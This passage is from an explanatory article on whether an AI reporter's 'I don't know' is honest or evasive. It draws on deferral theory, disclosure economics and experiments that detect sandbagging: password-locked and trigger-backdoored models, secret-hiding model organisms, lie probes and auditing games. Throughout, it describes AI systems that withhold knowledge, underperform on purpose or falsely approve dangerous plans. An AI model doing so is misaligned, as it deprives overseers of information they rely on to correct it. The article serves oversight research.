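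In all three cases, the reporter needs something narrower than a verdict. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), on medical language models, separates asking for more information about a patient from handing the case to a clinician. After asking, the model still makes the decision, using the new information along with what it already had. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a similar idea to models that first identify features a human can understand and then use them to reach an answer. Such a model can ask a human about one uncertain feature and work out the rest itself. A reporter could likewise ask whether a van outside the vault belongs to the owner, which a human can answer without understanding the plan.

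Models often fail to ask when they should. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases. Most gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts judged to have insufficient evidence, even though the instructions allowed abstaining. Mistral-3.1-24B made this mistake less often, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough evidence.

The question can also go to someone other than the overseer. A specialist in camera hardware might have a 90% chance of being right about the memory access, while the overseer has a 55% chance. The deferral rule then favours the specialist, as long as the developers have an independent way to check how often specialists are right.

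### Asking for help when mistakes can't be undone

A separate line of research studies how often a learner must consult a human to avoid disaster. Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first mistake destroys the diamond. In this research, the learner can ask a mentor, who chooses the action for it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 99%, then looks for the course of action with the best worst case across them. The agent consults a mentor if the mentor would do better by at least a random margin under a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor, or if every option has a worst-case value of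 zero.

They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The proof gives no limit on how many requests this takes. The bound on harm is more definite. For an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, the following holds over the agent's whole lifetime:

probability that the agent causes it first ≤ (1 − β) / *w*

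Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event occurs. If β is high enough, the agent keeps that world among those it considers, so the worst-case reward after causing the event is zero. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent in advance.

The agent must be extremely cautious. If *w* is one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The true world must also be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

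*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this kind of reasoning over world models. It measures harm as the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* steps without a catastrophe, minus the learner's chance. Its first result is that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of requests for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the learner can't infer the right action in one region from the right action in another. It therefore has to guess in every region it hasn't asked about. Each wrong guess adds a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate.

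The positive result requires two further assumptions. Advice that was safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner mostly follows its best estimate of that rule. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its estimate. The estimates keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check keeps each one from being very dangerous.

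Both the harm and the rate of requests fall to zero as *T* grows, at speeds that depend on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on harm shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the bound on the total number of requests grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). The table gives these factors for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Factor in the bound on harm | Factor in the bound on requests |
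|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The theorem guarantees very little after a million steps in ten dimensions, and describing a vault and its machinery would take many more than ten.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions close off later options. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the request factor for ten dimensions falls to about 530,000. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is and assumes that the learner observes the full state of the world, which camera footage alone does not show.

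All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they depend on what the mentor has to do. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. A human asked to guard the vault might lock the door, but might approve a theft if asked to review a complicated plan with reassuring footage. If the learner treats that approval as the mentor's chosen action and copies it, the diamond is stolen even though the learner has done as well as the mentor.

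## The difference between abstention and evasion

Rules for abstaining and deferring help overseers only if the reporter says "I don't know" when its confidence really is low. A reporter that is 97% sure the diamond is gone can use the same words, and it is then evading. More exactly, a reporter evades a question when all of these conditions hold:

- Its credence in some answer is above the threshold that its overseers have set or accepted for that answer.
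- It gives no answer to the question.
- Its response implies that it has no answer to give.

Suppose overseers want to hear "unsafe" whenever the probability of danger is above 60%, and "safe" whenever it is below 2%. A reporter that says "I don't know" at 30% is being honest, but at 70% it is evading. It is also evading at 1%, because it is withholding good news. If it says "safe" at 70%, it is lying rather than evading, because it has given an answer.

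The definition leaves out motive because overseers lose the same information whatever the motive, and because developers can rarely establish why an AI system gave a particular response.

The credence has to be the reporter's own. If the predictor represents a theft but the reporter never learned to read that part of the predictor, the reporter's "I don't know" is honest, though the system as a whole still fails ARC's test.

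### Hard cases

An open refusal, such as "I won't say", isn't evasion, because the overseer knows that the reporter may have an answer. "I can't answer that" is less clear, since it could mean that the reporter doesn't know or that it has instructions not to tell. Refusals can also reveal more than the developers intended. If a reporter refuses to tell visitors where the diamond is only when the diamond has left the vault, they can infer from a refusal that it's gone. To keep the secret, the reporter would have to refuse every time. It should keep no such secrets from its overseers, but a refusal at least shows them that something needs fixing.

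A vague answer is evasive when it falsely suggests that the reporter can't be more precise. For example, a reporter with 70% credence that a plan is dangerous could say that the risk is "somewhere between 1% and 90%", which is evasive even though it is true. But an imprecise answer can also be a full one. If an overseer asks only whether the diamond has left the vault, "It's somewhere in the city" is enough, even if the reporter knows the street.

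A reporter can also answer a different question from the one asked. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, it might reply that the camera shows a diamond there. If it knows that someone has tampered with the camera, the reply is evasive at best, because it implies that the reporter has no better evidence than the footage. An overseer who takes the reply as a "yes" ends up with a false belief, which is worse than having no answer. The reporter could avoid both problems by saying that it is describing the footage and not the vault.

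The same "I don't know" at the same credence can be honest or evasive, depending on what threshold the overseers believe the reporter uses. Suppose they believe it will call a plan unsafe at 60%, but it waits for 95%. They will take "I don't know" to mean a risk between 2% and 60%, when it could be 94%. With the same losses as in the earlier examples, approving the plan at 94% has an expected loss of 94, compared with 0.3 for blocking it. If the developers had disclosed the 95% threshold, the same answer would have been honest, though less useful. A reporter that assigns a 50% risk to plans that turn out dangerous 70% of the time is badly calibrated, but it isn't hiding anything.

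Choosing not to find out the answer doesn't count as evasion under this definition. Suppose a reporter has a credence of 50% that the diamond is gone, and a weight sensor would settle the question. If it reads the sensor, it will have to say "gone" half the time, whereas if it never does, it can truthfully say "I don't know" every time. The overseers are then as uninformed as they would be after an evasion, so a rule against evasion isn't enough. They also need to specify which checks the reporter must run before it abstains, and have it say which ones it ran. If it honestly answers "I don't know, and I haven't read the weight sensor", the overseers know what to do next.

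A reporter that learned to say "I don't know" from puzzled labellers may still have a confident credence. Its answer would then meet the definition of evasion, even though neither the reporter nor its developers meant to hide anything. If training instead erased the knowledge, or never gave the reporter access to it, the reporter really doesn't know, and the training is at fault. Developers might recover a hidden answer from the existing model, but they would have to retrain or rebuild a model that lacks it.

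### What AI companies' published rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, when Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The passage rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the best available. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should be open that it is declining.

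This rule separates an open refusal from an evasive "I don't know" in the same way as the definition above. It also covers the case of the unread sensor, because a reporter that skipped a useful check would have to say so.

According to *Claude’s Constitution is an Excellent Guide for Humans Too*, the constitution treats deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice". Claude may still choose what to emphasise. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude can comfort them by pointing out that hindsight brings a clarity they didn't have at the time. But an overseer who asks whether an approval led to a theft needs a direct answer.

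Anthropic says that it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A reporter would be a specialised model, and its developers would probably want a stricter rule on emphasis.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that knows the answer but says "I don't know" clearly breaks that rule.

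*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should make their actions legible and flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. This goes further than a rule against evasion, which applies only once someone has asked. A model that detected a tampered camera would have to report it unprompted.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Another weakness for this purpose is that users can explicitly override the rule "Do not lie", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the user-level rules of the 2025 version. That makes sense for games and fiction, but a reporter would need a rule that no one who wants a plan approved can override.

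Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe goals. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So an overseer can't take a published rule as evidence that a particular "I don't know" is sincere.

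*Truthful AI* proposes a standard that relies less on what a system believes. It focuses on negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell. An assessor could apply this standard to a reporter that learned to say "I don't know" from puzzled labellers, without proving intent. But it would not catch the reporter that left the sensor unread, because that reporter's "I don't know" is true. Anthropic's rule on making shortcomings clear handles that case better.

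### When silence is bad news

An overseer still has to decide what to conclude from silence. Economists have worked out what to conclude when the speaker wants to make a good impression and can hide evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose sellers of vault doors have tested each door's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and can show buyers a certificate that nobody can forge. Buyers pay a price equal to the strength they expect. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect an average door and pay 0.5. Every seller with a door above 0.5 would then earn more by showing the certificate. The doors still without one would average 0.25, so sellers with doors above 0.25 would show theirs too. The average would then fall to 0.125, and so on until only the worst door is left without a certificate.

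The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument, now known as unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Buyers don't need a law that forces disclosure if they know that the seller has the evidence and assume the worst when the seller doesn't show it.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can remain credible if buyers aren't sure the seller has any evidence. Suppose the seller has tested the door with probability *p*, and a seller without a test result can't prove it has none. Let *t* be the price buyers pay for a door with no certificate. A seller with a result shows it if the door's strength is above *t* and hides it otherwise.

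Silent sellers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all sellers never ran the test, and their doors average 0.5. A share *p* × *t* ran it and are hiding the result, and their doors average *t*/2. The price has to equal the average strength of all these doors:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

The solution is:

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the seller has a result | Hides results below | Share of sellers who stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a result |
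|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As sellers become better informed, silence becomes rarer but more suspicious. When half of sellers have a result, most silent sellers have none, but when 99% have one, nine in ten silent sellers are hiding theirs. If a reporter had a similar reason to hide bad news, overseers should trust its "I don't know" less as the AI behind it improved.

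Buyers' suspicion also lowers the price that honest sellers get. A seller who never tested their door has a door of average strength, worth 0.5, but gets only 0.24 for it if 90% of other sellers have test results. Overseers who learned to distrust "I don't know" would similarly block some safe plans about which the reporter really had no information.

### When experts would rather guess

Dye's sellers say too little because they care about the buyer's decision, whereas an expert who cares about looking competent says too much. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models a decision-maker who consults such an expert, using the example of an environmental agency that asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful.

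The expert is either competent or incompetent, and the question is either answerable or not. A competent expert learns the truth if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. The decision-maker hears the expert's report, chooses a policy, and later judges how likely the expert is to be competent.

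Suppose half of experts are competent, a quarter of questions are answerable, and the answers "harmful" and "harmless" are equally likely. If 1,000 experts each get one question and report honestly, all 500 incompetent experts say "I don't know", and so do the 375 competent ones whose questions are unanswerable. An expert who says this therefore has a 375/875, or 43%, chance of being competent. The other 125 competent experts give an answer, so anyone who answers looks certain to be competent.

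If nobody ever checks the answer, an uninformed expert can raise that figure from 43% to 100% by guessing. Checking later whether the answer was right reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. Half of all guesses will be right and make the expert look fully competent. A wrong guess shows only that the expert was uninformed, which "I don't know" would have shown anyway, so the figure stays at 43%. Guessing therefore gives 71% on average, compared with 43% for admitting ignorance.

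The argument depends on how the decision-maker interprets a wrong guess. If she assumed that only incompetent experts guess wrongly, experts would have more to fear from guessing. Backus and Little rule this assumption out because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question knows no more about the chemical than an incompetent one and has the same reasons to guess, so she has no basis for blaming the guess on incompetence.

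The competent expert knows that the question is unanswerable, so Backus and Little propose checking instead whether the question can be answered. The next table assumes that the decision-maker expects everyone to be honest. It shows an incompetent expert's expected reputation, meaning the average probability of competence that the decision-maker would assign to that expert.

| What the decision-maker checks | After "I don't know" | After a guess |
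|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% |
| Whether the answer was right | 43% | 71% |
| Whether the question was answerable | 37.5% | 25% |
| Both | 37.5% | 12.5% |

If someone checks whether the question was answerable, a guess exposes an incompetent expert as a bluffer in the 75% of cases where it was not. Saying "I don't know" is safer because competent experts also say it in those cases. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has even more reason to say it, because guessing gives a reputation of zero. Saying "I don't know" gives a reputation of 50%, since equal numbers of competent and incompetent experts do so.

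This doesn't always make everyone honest. If 60% of questions were answerable, an incompetent expert would expect a reputation of 60% from guessing and only 20% from saying "I don't know". Competent experts would still admit ignorance, but incompetent ones would often bluff. Easier questions can therefore lead to worse advice. A higher share of competent experts has the opposite effect, because saying "I don't know" then damages a reputation less.

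To find out whether a question was answerable, decision-makers can consult several experts or have someone who understands research methods evaluate the claims. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that organisations have experts manage other experts. It also points out that an unanswerable question can still have an answer. For example, a consultant may be unable to estimate demand from a company's existing data, even though a price experiment would reveal it.

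### A reporter with no stake of its own

An AI reporter's training reward can give it the same incentives to evade as a seller or an expert protecting a career. If developers reward the whole system when its plans go ahead, a reporter that hides bad news will get more reward, just as Dye's seller gains by staying silent. If human raters prefer confident answers, training will favour bluffing, as in Backus and Little's model. Neither incentive arises if the reporter gets a fixed reward for abstaining and is otherwise rewarded only for being correct, as long as the developers can tell which answers are correct.

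Training reinforces whatever behavior earns more reward, so a reporter could learn to evade without ever reasoning about what its overseers will conclude.

Unravelling is less likely to carry over, because it requires evidence that the speaker can show. A reporter can't show its credence. It can sometimes point to evidence of danger, such as the memory location a plan uses to corrupt the camera, but a single item rarely proves a plan safe. An honest reporter with good news might therefore have nothing to show, and overseers who assumed the worst would be wrong.

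Unlike Dye's seller, a reporter that can only make claims can also lie. If its reward rises with approvals, a false "safe" earns more reward than "I don't know" unless someone catches and penalises it. Evasion is therefore most likely where developers penalise false statements about plans but can't tell whether an "I don't know" is sincere. Blocking every plan on which the reporter abstains would remove the reward for hiding bad news by abstaining, but could push the reporter towards false claims of safety.

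Dye's central assumption, that the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has evidence, fits a reporter well. Overseers can adjust *p* to the question. "I don't know" is suspicious when they ask whether the vault door locked, because the predictor almost certainly has information about that. The same answer is believable if a true random-number generator controls the lock and they ask how it will behave, which the predictor can't predict.

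The pessimistic half of Backus and Little's result applies less strongly to an AI reporter. Their decision-maker can punish a wrong guess only by thinking less of the expert, but developers can penalize errors heavily enough to make guessing worse than abstaining, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with logic puzzles. Checking answers is then enough to discourage guessing, at least on questions where developers know the truth.

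Where developers can't check answers, they may still be able to check whether a question can be answered. If no sensor covers a back room and nothing else carries information about it, a reporter that confidently describes what is inside must be bluffing. It is harder to show that a question was answerable, because that requires showing that the predictor had the answer, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve. Even then, an "I don't know" could come from a reporter that failed to find the answer in the predictor or from one that found it and withheld it.

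Backus and Little also assume that a question's difficulty has nothing to do with its answer, so a chemical is no more likely to be harmful when a question about it can't be answered. A planner that searches for convincing footage breaks this assumption, because the plans that are hardest to judge may be the ones that tamper with the camera. Even an honest "I don't know" would then be a warning about the plan, as it was when the selective reporter abstained on all 20 dangerous plans.

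## Tests for whether an "I don't know" is genuine

To tell an evasive "I don't know" from an honest one, overseers need to know whether the reporter's credence in some answer was above the agreed threshold. They can't observe that credence directly, so they must infer it from the reporter's behaviour or its internal activations. Most of the relevant experiments use language models, and many are about "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), which can mean giving wrong answers as well as abstaining.

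### Forcing an answer

The simplest test is to remove the option of abstaining and see how often the reporter is right. Ling, Liu and colleagues tried this on three commercial models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026). Each question gave a list of facts and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. All the questions had a definite answer.

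When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

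The researchers then made the models answer the true/false questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right. But when asked why they had abstained, in at least 94.6% of cases they said the question was objectively unanswerable, rather than too hard for them. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers a habit of abstaining, even on questions the models can solve.

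The 66% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, so the models had some information. But a model that honestly abstained whenever its confidence was below 90% would also beat 50% when forced to answer. If its confidence on the skipped questions ranged evenly from 50% to 82%, it would get 66% of them right.

"Unknown" in this test also meant that the facts didn't settle the conclusion. If a model gives a 46% probability to "unsettled", 36% to "true" and 18% to "false", "unknown" is its best answer. According to the follow-up prompt, reasoning could settle the question, which rules out "unsettled". That leaves "true" twice as likely as "false", so a well-calibrated model would now be right 67% of the time by answering "true".

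Ling and colleagues calculate that if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew 32% of the answers they withheld (0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 50% = 66%). They treat this as a lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect real uncertainty. But it is closer to an upper bound on the share of answers the models knew for certain, because leaning towards the right answer without being sure also raises the score. If confidence matches accuracy, at most 40% of the abstentions could have been above a 90% confidence threshold, and possibly none were. With a 60% threshold, an average of 66% would mean that the models had withheld at least some answers they should have given.

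Forced accuracy also varied widely around the average. On the dataset with longer proofs, GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of questions and got 52.5% of those right when forced to answer, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so those abstentions look well founded. For another combination of model and dataset, forced accuracy was as high as 83.4%.

The random-word result shows that the models weren't just reacting to the word "Unknown", but their doubt may still have been real, because they were still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". A model with real doubts would use whatever third label it had. A better test would be to ask only whether the conclusion was true or false and then list "Triangular" as an option. If models still chose it for a third of the questions, real doubt would be a poor explanation.

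One example suggests that offering "Unknown" as an answer can make a model search less thoroughly. GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove a conclusion when it didn't have that option. When it did, it wrote that no fact established a step it needed, and answered "Unknown". This could be a sincere mistake, and similar mistakes would explain why the models gave problems with the questions as their reason for abstaining. Such a reporter would not be evading, but its overseers would still miss an answer it could have worked out.

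The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions that were undetermined, so their abstentions carried some information. Ling and colleagues warn that the versions they used, which were hosted by a partner company, perform very differently from the public ones.

Overseers can score forced answers only when they know the truth. Even then, a reporter that is withholding an answer may give a wrong one when forced.

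### Scores below chance

Psychologists face the same problem with people who may be faking memory loss, and they test for it by asking questions with two equally plausible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right, while someone who avoids the correct answers will get fewer.

Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes the case of Randy, who claimed to have no memory of stabbing his girlfriend to death. Investigators reconstructed the crime without telling him the details, and used them to write 25 two-choice questions. Ten forensic psychologists then picked the more plausible answer to each. This exposed five questions on which one answer looked likelier than the other, leaving 20 for the test. Randy got 14 of them wrong. The probability of getting at least 14 wrong by guessing is the number of ways to do so divided by the number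 of possible answer patterns:

(38,760 + 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 5.8%

Jelicic reads this as a chance of less than 6% that the amnesia was genuine, which is a mistake. The 5.8% is the probability of such a score if Randy was guessing, not the probability that he was guessing given the score. If one in ten such claims were false and half of the people making them scored this badly, about half of those with Randy's score would have genuine amnesia. (The court also had other evidence, and rejected his claim.)

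More questions make the test more sensitive. For the probability of a chance result to fall below 1%, a person must get at least 16 of 20 questions wrong, 63 of 100, or 538 of 1,000. A reporter can easily answer thousands of questions, so even a slight tendency to avoid the truth would show up.

However, the wrong answers must not be more attractive than the right ones. If overseers forced a human simulator to answer questions about 20 hidden thefts, it would say every time that the diamond was safe, and score zero. That score would look like deliberate avoidance even though the simulator was only repeating what a human would believe. Overseers could do as the panel of psychologists did and discard questions on which the footage favours one answer.

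The test also misses many people who are pretending not to know. In laboratory studies, it catches 40–60% of them and correctly clears about 95% of people who really don't know (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). Around 45–50% of pretenders mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

Orthey and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in 73 people who were pretending to be red-green colour-blind. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a standard test of 100 questions, ranking by number of switches placed a pretender above a simulated colour-blind person 69% of the time. Another version varied how faint the colours were, which made some questions look harder without affecting someone who was really colour-blind. Only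 27.8% of pretenders showed a significant bias towards right or wrong answers as the colours faded, compared with 5% of the simulated cases. An AI with access to a random-number generator could avoid both patterns by using it to choose its answers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the basic test on three small language models, using questions with ten options. He told them to underperform and measured each model's accuracy in four subjects. None of the 12 scores was significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. When told instead to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, which shows that they could avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform didn't make them do so.

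The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, but mainly by favouring options in the middle of the list. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options, and the model still chose option E about half the time. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was in position E and 4.3% when it was in position A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. Overseers could look for this bias, but the evidence comes from one small model, and nobody knows how often harmless prompts produce the same pattern.

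A score well below chance is strong evidence of knowledge if the questions are fair, but a score at chance is only weak evidence of ignorance.

### Related questions and actions

Overseers can also ask about something that depends on the withheld answer. Suppose a reporter says it doesn't know whether the diamond is gone, and the overseer asks what the weight sensor under the pedestal will show. The sensor gives the right reading 90% of the time. If *q* is the reporter's credence that the diamond is gone, it should expect the sensor to read "empty" with probability:

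0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

If the reporter predicts "empty" with 80% probability, *q* must be 87.5%. That is well above the overseers' 60% threshold for answering "unsafe", so either the first answer was evasive or the reporter failed to connect the two questions. Asking the questions in separate sessions would make it harder for the reporter to adjust one answer to fit the other. Overseers can check the prediction by reading the sensor, even if they don't understand the plan.

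Consistent answers are much weaker evidence. A careful evader could pass by answering 50% to both questions. A human simulator could also pass, because the human beliefs it reports may be consistent with each other.

Another approach is to give the system a task that requires the knowledge it claims to lack. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built newer versions and asked one to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine verb form. The model chose the feminine, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

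One translation is weak evidence, because the model has to choose some form. Overseers would need to see the same choice across many tasks, and a different pattern from a comparable model that doesn't have the information. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a trained model may have learned a reflex without a belief behind it. If a planner cancels the vault's guard because the diamond is gone, some part of the system has that information, but the reporter may not.

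The pattern of answers across many questions can also help. Genuine performance declines as questions get harder. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people faking a cognitive impairment did worse than chance on easy questions and moved towards chance on hard ones. A reporter that can predict a complicated plan but says it doesn't know whether a door locked would be similarly suspicious.

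*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this idea to language models by measuring how unusual each model's pattern of answers is. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, the measure detected selective underperformance but mostly missed underperformance across all questions. A model that imitates a weaker one might also go undetected, since its pattern of answers would look like that of an honest but less capable model.

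### Signals inside the model

Friedl and colleagues' theorem concerns training on behaviour alone, which is one reason to look at internal states as well. Ling and colleagues did so with three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers of internal states. They used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into probabilities for the next word, to show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

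Adding "unknown" to the allowed answers "proved" and "disproved" sharply raised the probability of "unknown" in the last eight layers. At the final layer, its odds relative to the other two answers typically rose by a factor of about 120,000 in the version fine-tuned on example responses. The factor was about 220 in the version that was only pretrained, and about 2 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

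Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override of a correct answer the model had already formed. But a model is unlikely to answer "unknown" when the prompt doesn't allow it, so some increase was inevitable. They also acknowledge not checking whether the middle layers contained the correct answer. The large difference between the three versions is better evidence that fine-tuning on examples strengthens the tendency to abstain.

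The signal was also a poor guide to individual abstentions. In the fine-tuned version, the odds of "unknown" differed by a factor of less than three between questions on which the model abstained and questions that it got wrong even without the extra option. The models' written reasoning didn't show whether abstentions were genuine either. When the three commercial models abstained, a classifier judged that their reasoning pointed to the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

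In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a more direct sign of ignorance in a Claude model, a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default and switches off when the model recognises a name. If a reporter had a similar circuit, overseers could check whether it was active during an abstention. An "I don't know" with strong signs of recognition would deserve a closer look. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question, so recognition wouldn't prove evasion. Most questions about a vault don't depend on a name, so overseers would first have to find an equivalent signal for those.

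Other researchers train probes to detect lies, including false claims of ignorance. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors based on activations or output probabilities, along with a language model judge that read the subject model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The first three detectors scored 0.81–0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on models trained to hide something. The judge scored 0.82, but the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

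A model may know the answer even if overseers find no internal evidence that it does. Cywiński and colleagues found that a model can refuse a direct question about a secret it knows without activating the secret at all. Overseers may therefore learn more by examining the model while it does a task that requires the information.

### Models trained to hide what they know

To check whether these tests work, researchers need cases where they already know what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their later work added the models that hid the user's gender and others that followed a coded instruction without revealing it. A second, smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques.

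The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a similar method succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instruction, but did much worse on the secret word. Methods that read activations helped less. In an early draft, those methods looked unrealistically good on the secret word, because the model had been trained on so little other material that the word appeared throughout its activations. The researchers corrected this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data.

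*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics, rather than models given artificial secrets. The models often refused or gave false answers about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. Removing the chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers and fine-tuning it on unrelated honest answers all helped to elicit the truth, but no technique eliminated the false answers. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Overseers could try the same with a reporter by showing it an earlier "I don't know" and asking whether it was true.

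Success on these models may only show that their secrets were easy to extract. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a harder case. They trained a model to report the types of security flaw in code that a weaker model, standing in for the overseer, usually finds, and to withhold the types that the weaker model usually misses. In its private reasoning, the trained model still identified the withheld flaws about as often as the original model did. The table shows how often three models revealed the flaws that the weaker model would miss. The password-locked model is an older design, trained to perform fully only when a prompt contains a password.

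| Method | Original model | Password-locked model | Finke and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0% |
| 64 steps of training on unrelated chat | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Two steps of training on the weaker model's answers | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

Questioning that worked fairly well on the older design got nothing from the new one, but training on the weaker model's answers broke the new model's resistance soon after those two steps. This training also damaged the original model, which had nothing to hide, so a failure to extract an answer afterwards may mean that the training destroyed the model's ability to answer. The new model is also an imperfect stand-in for an evasive reporter. It withholds whole types of flaw instead of judging what the overseer would miss in each case, and it calls flawed code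 secure, which is a lie and not an abstention.

In most of these experiments, the researchers know from the start that a model is hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, instead tested whether investigators could tell which models had been made to underperform. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, not told which were which, spent up to 160 person-hours examining them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

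When the investigators could also train the models, they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperformers, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose. This is a reason to use such training as a remedy before relying on it as a test, because overseers benefit from more correct answers whether or not the reporter was evading before. They would still need a correct answer to train on.

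### From suspicious behaviour to a verdict

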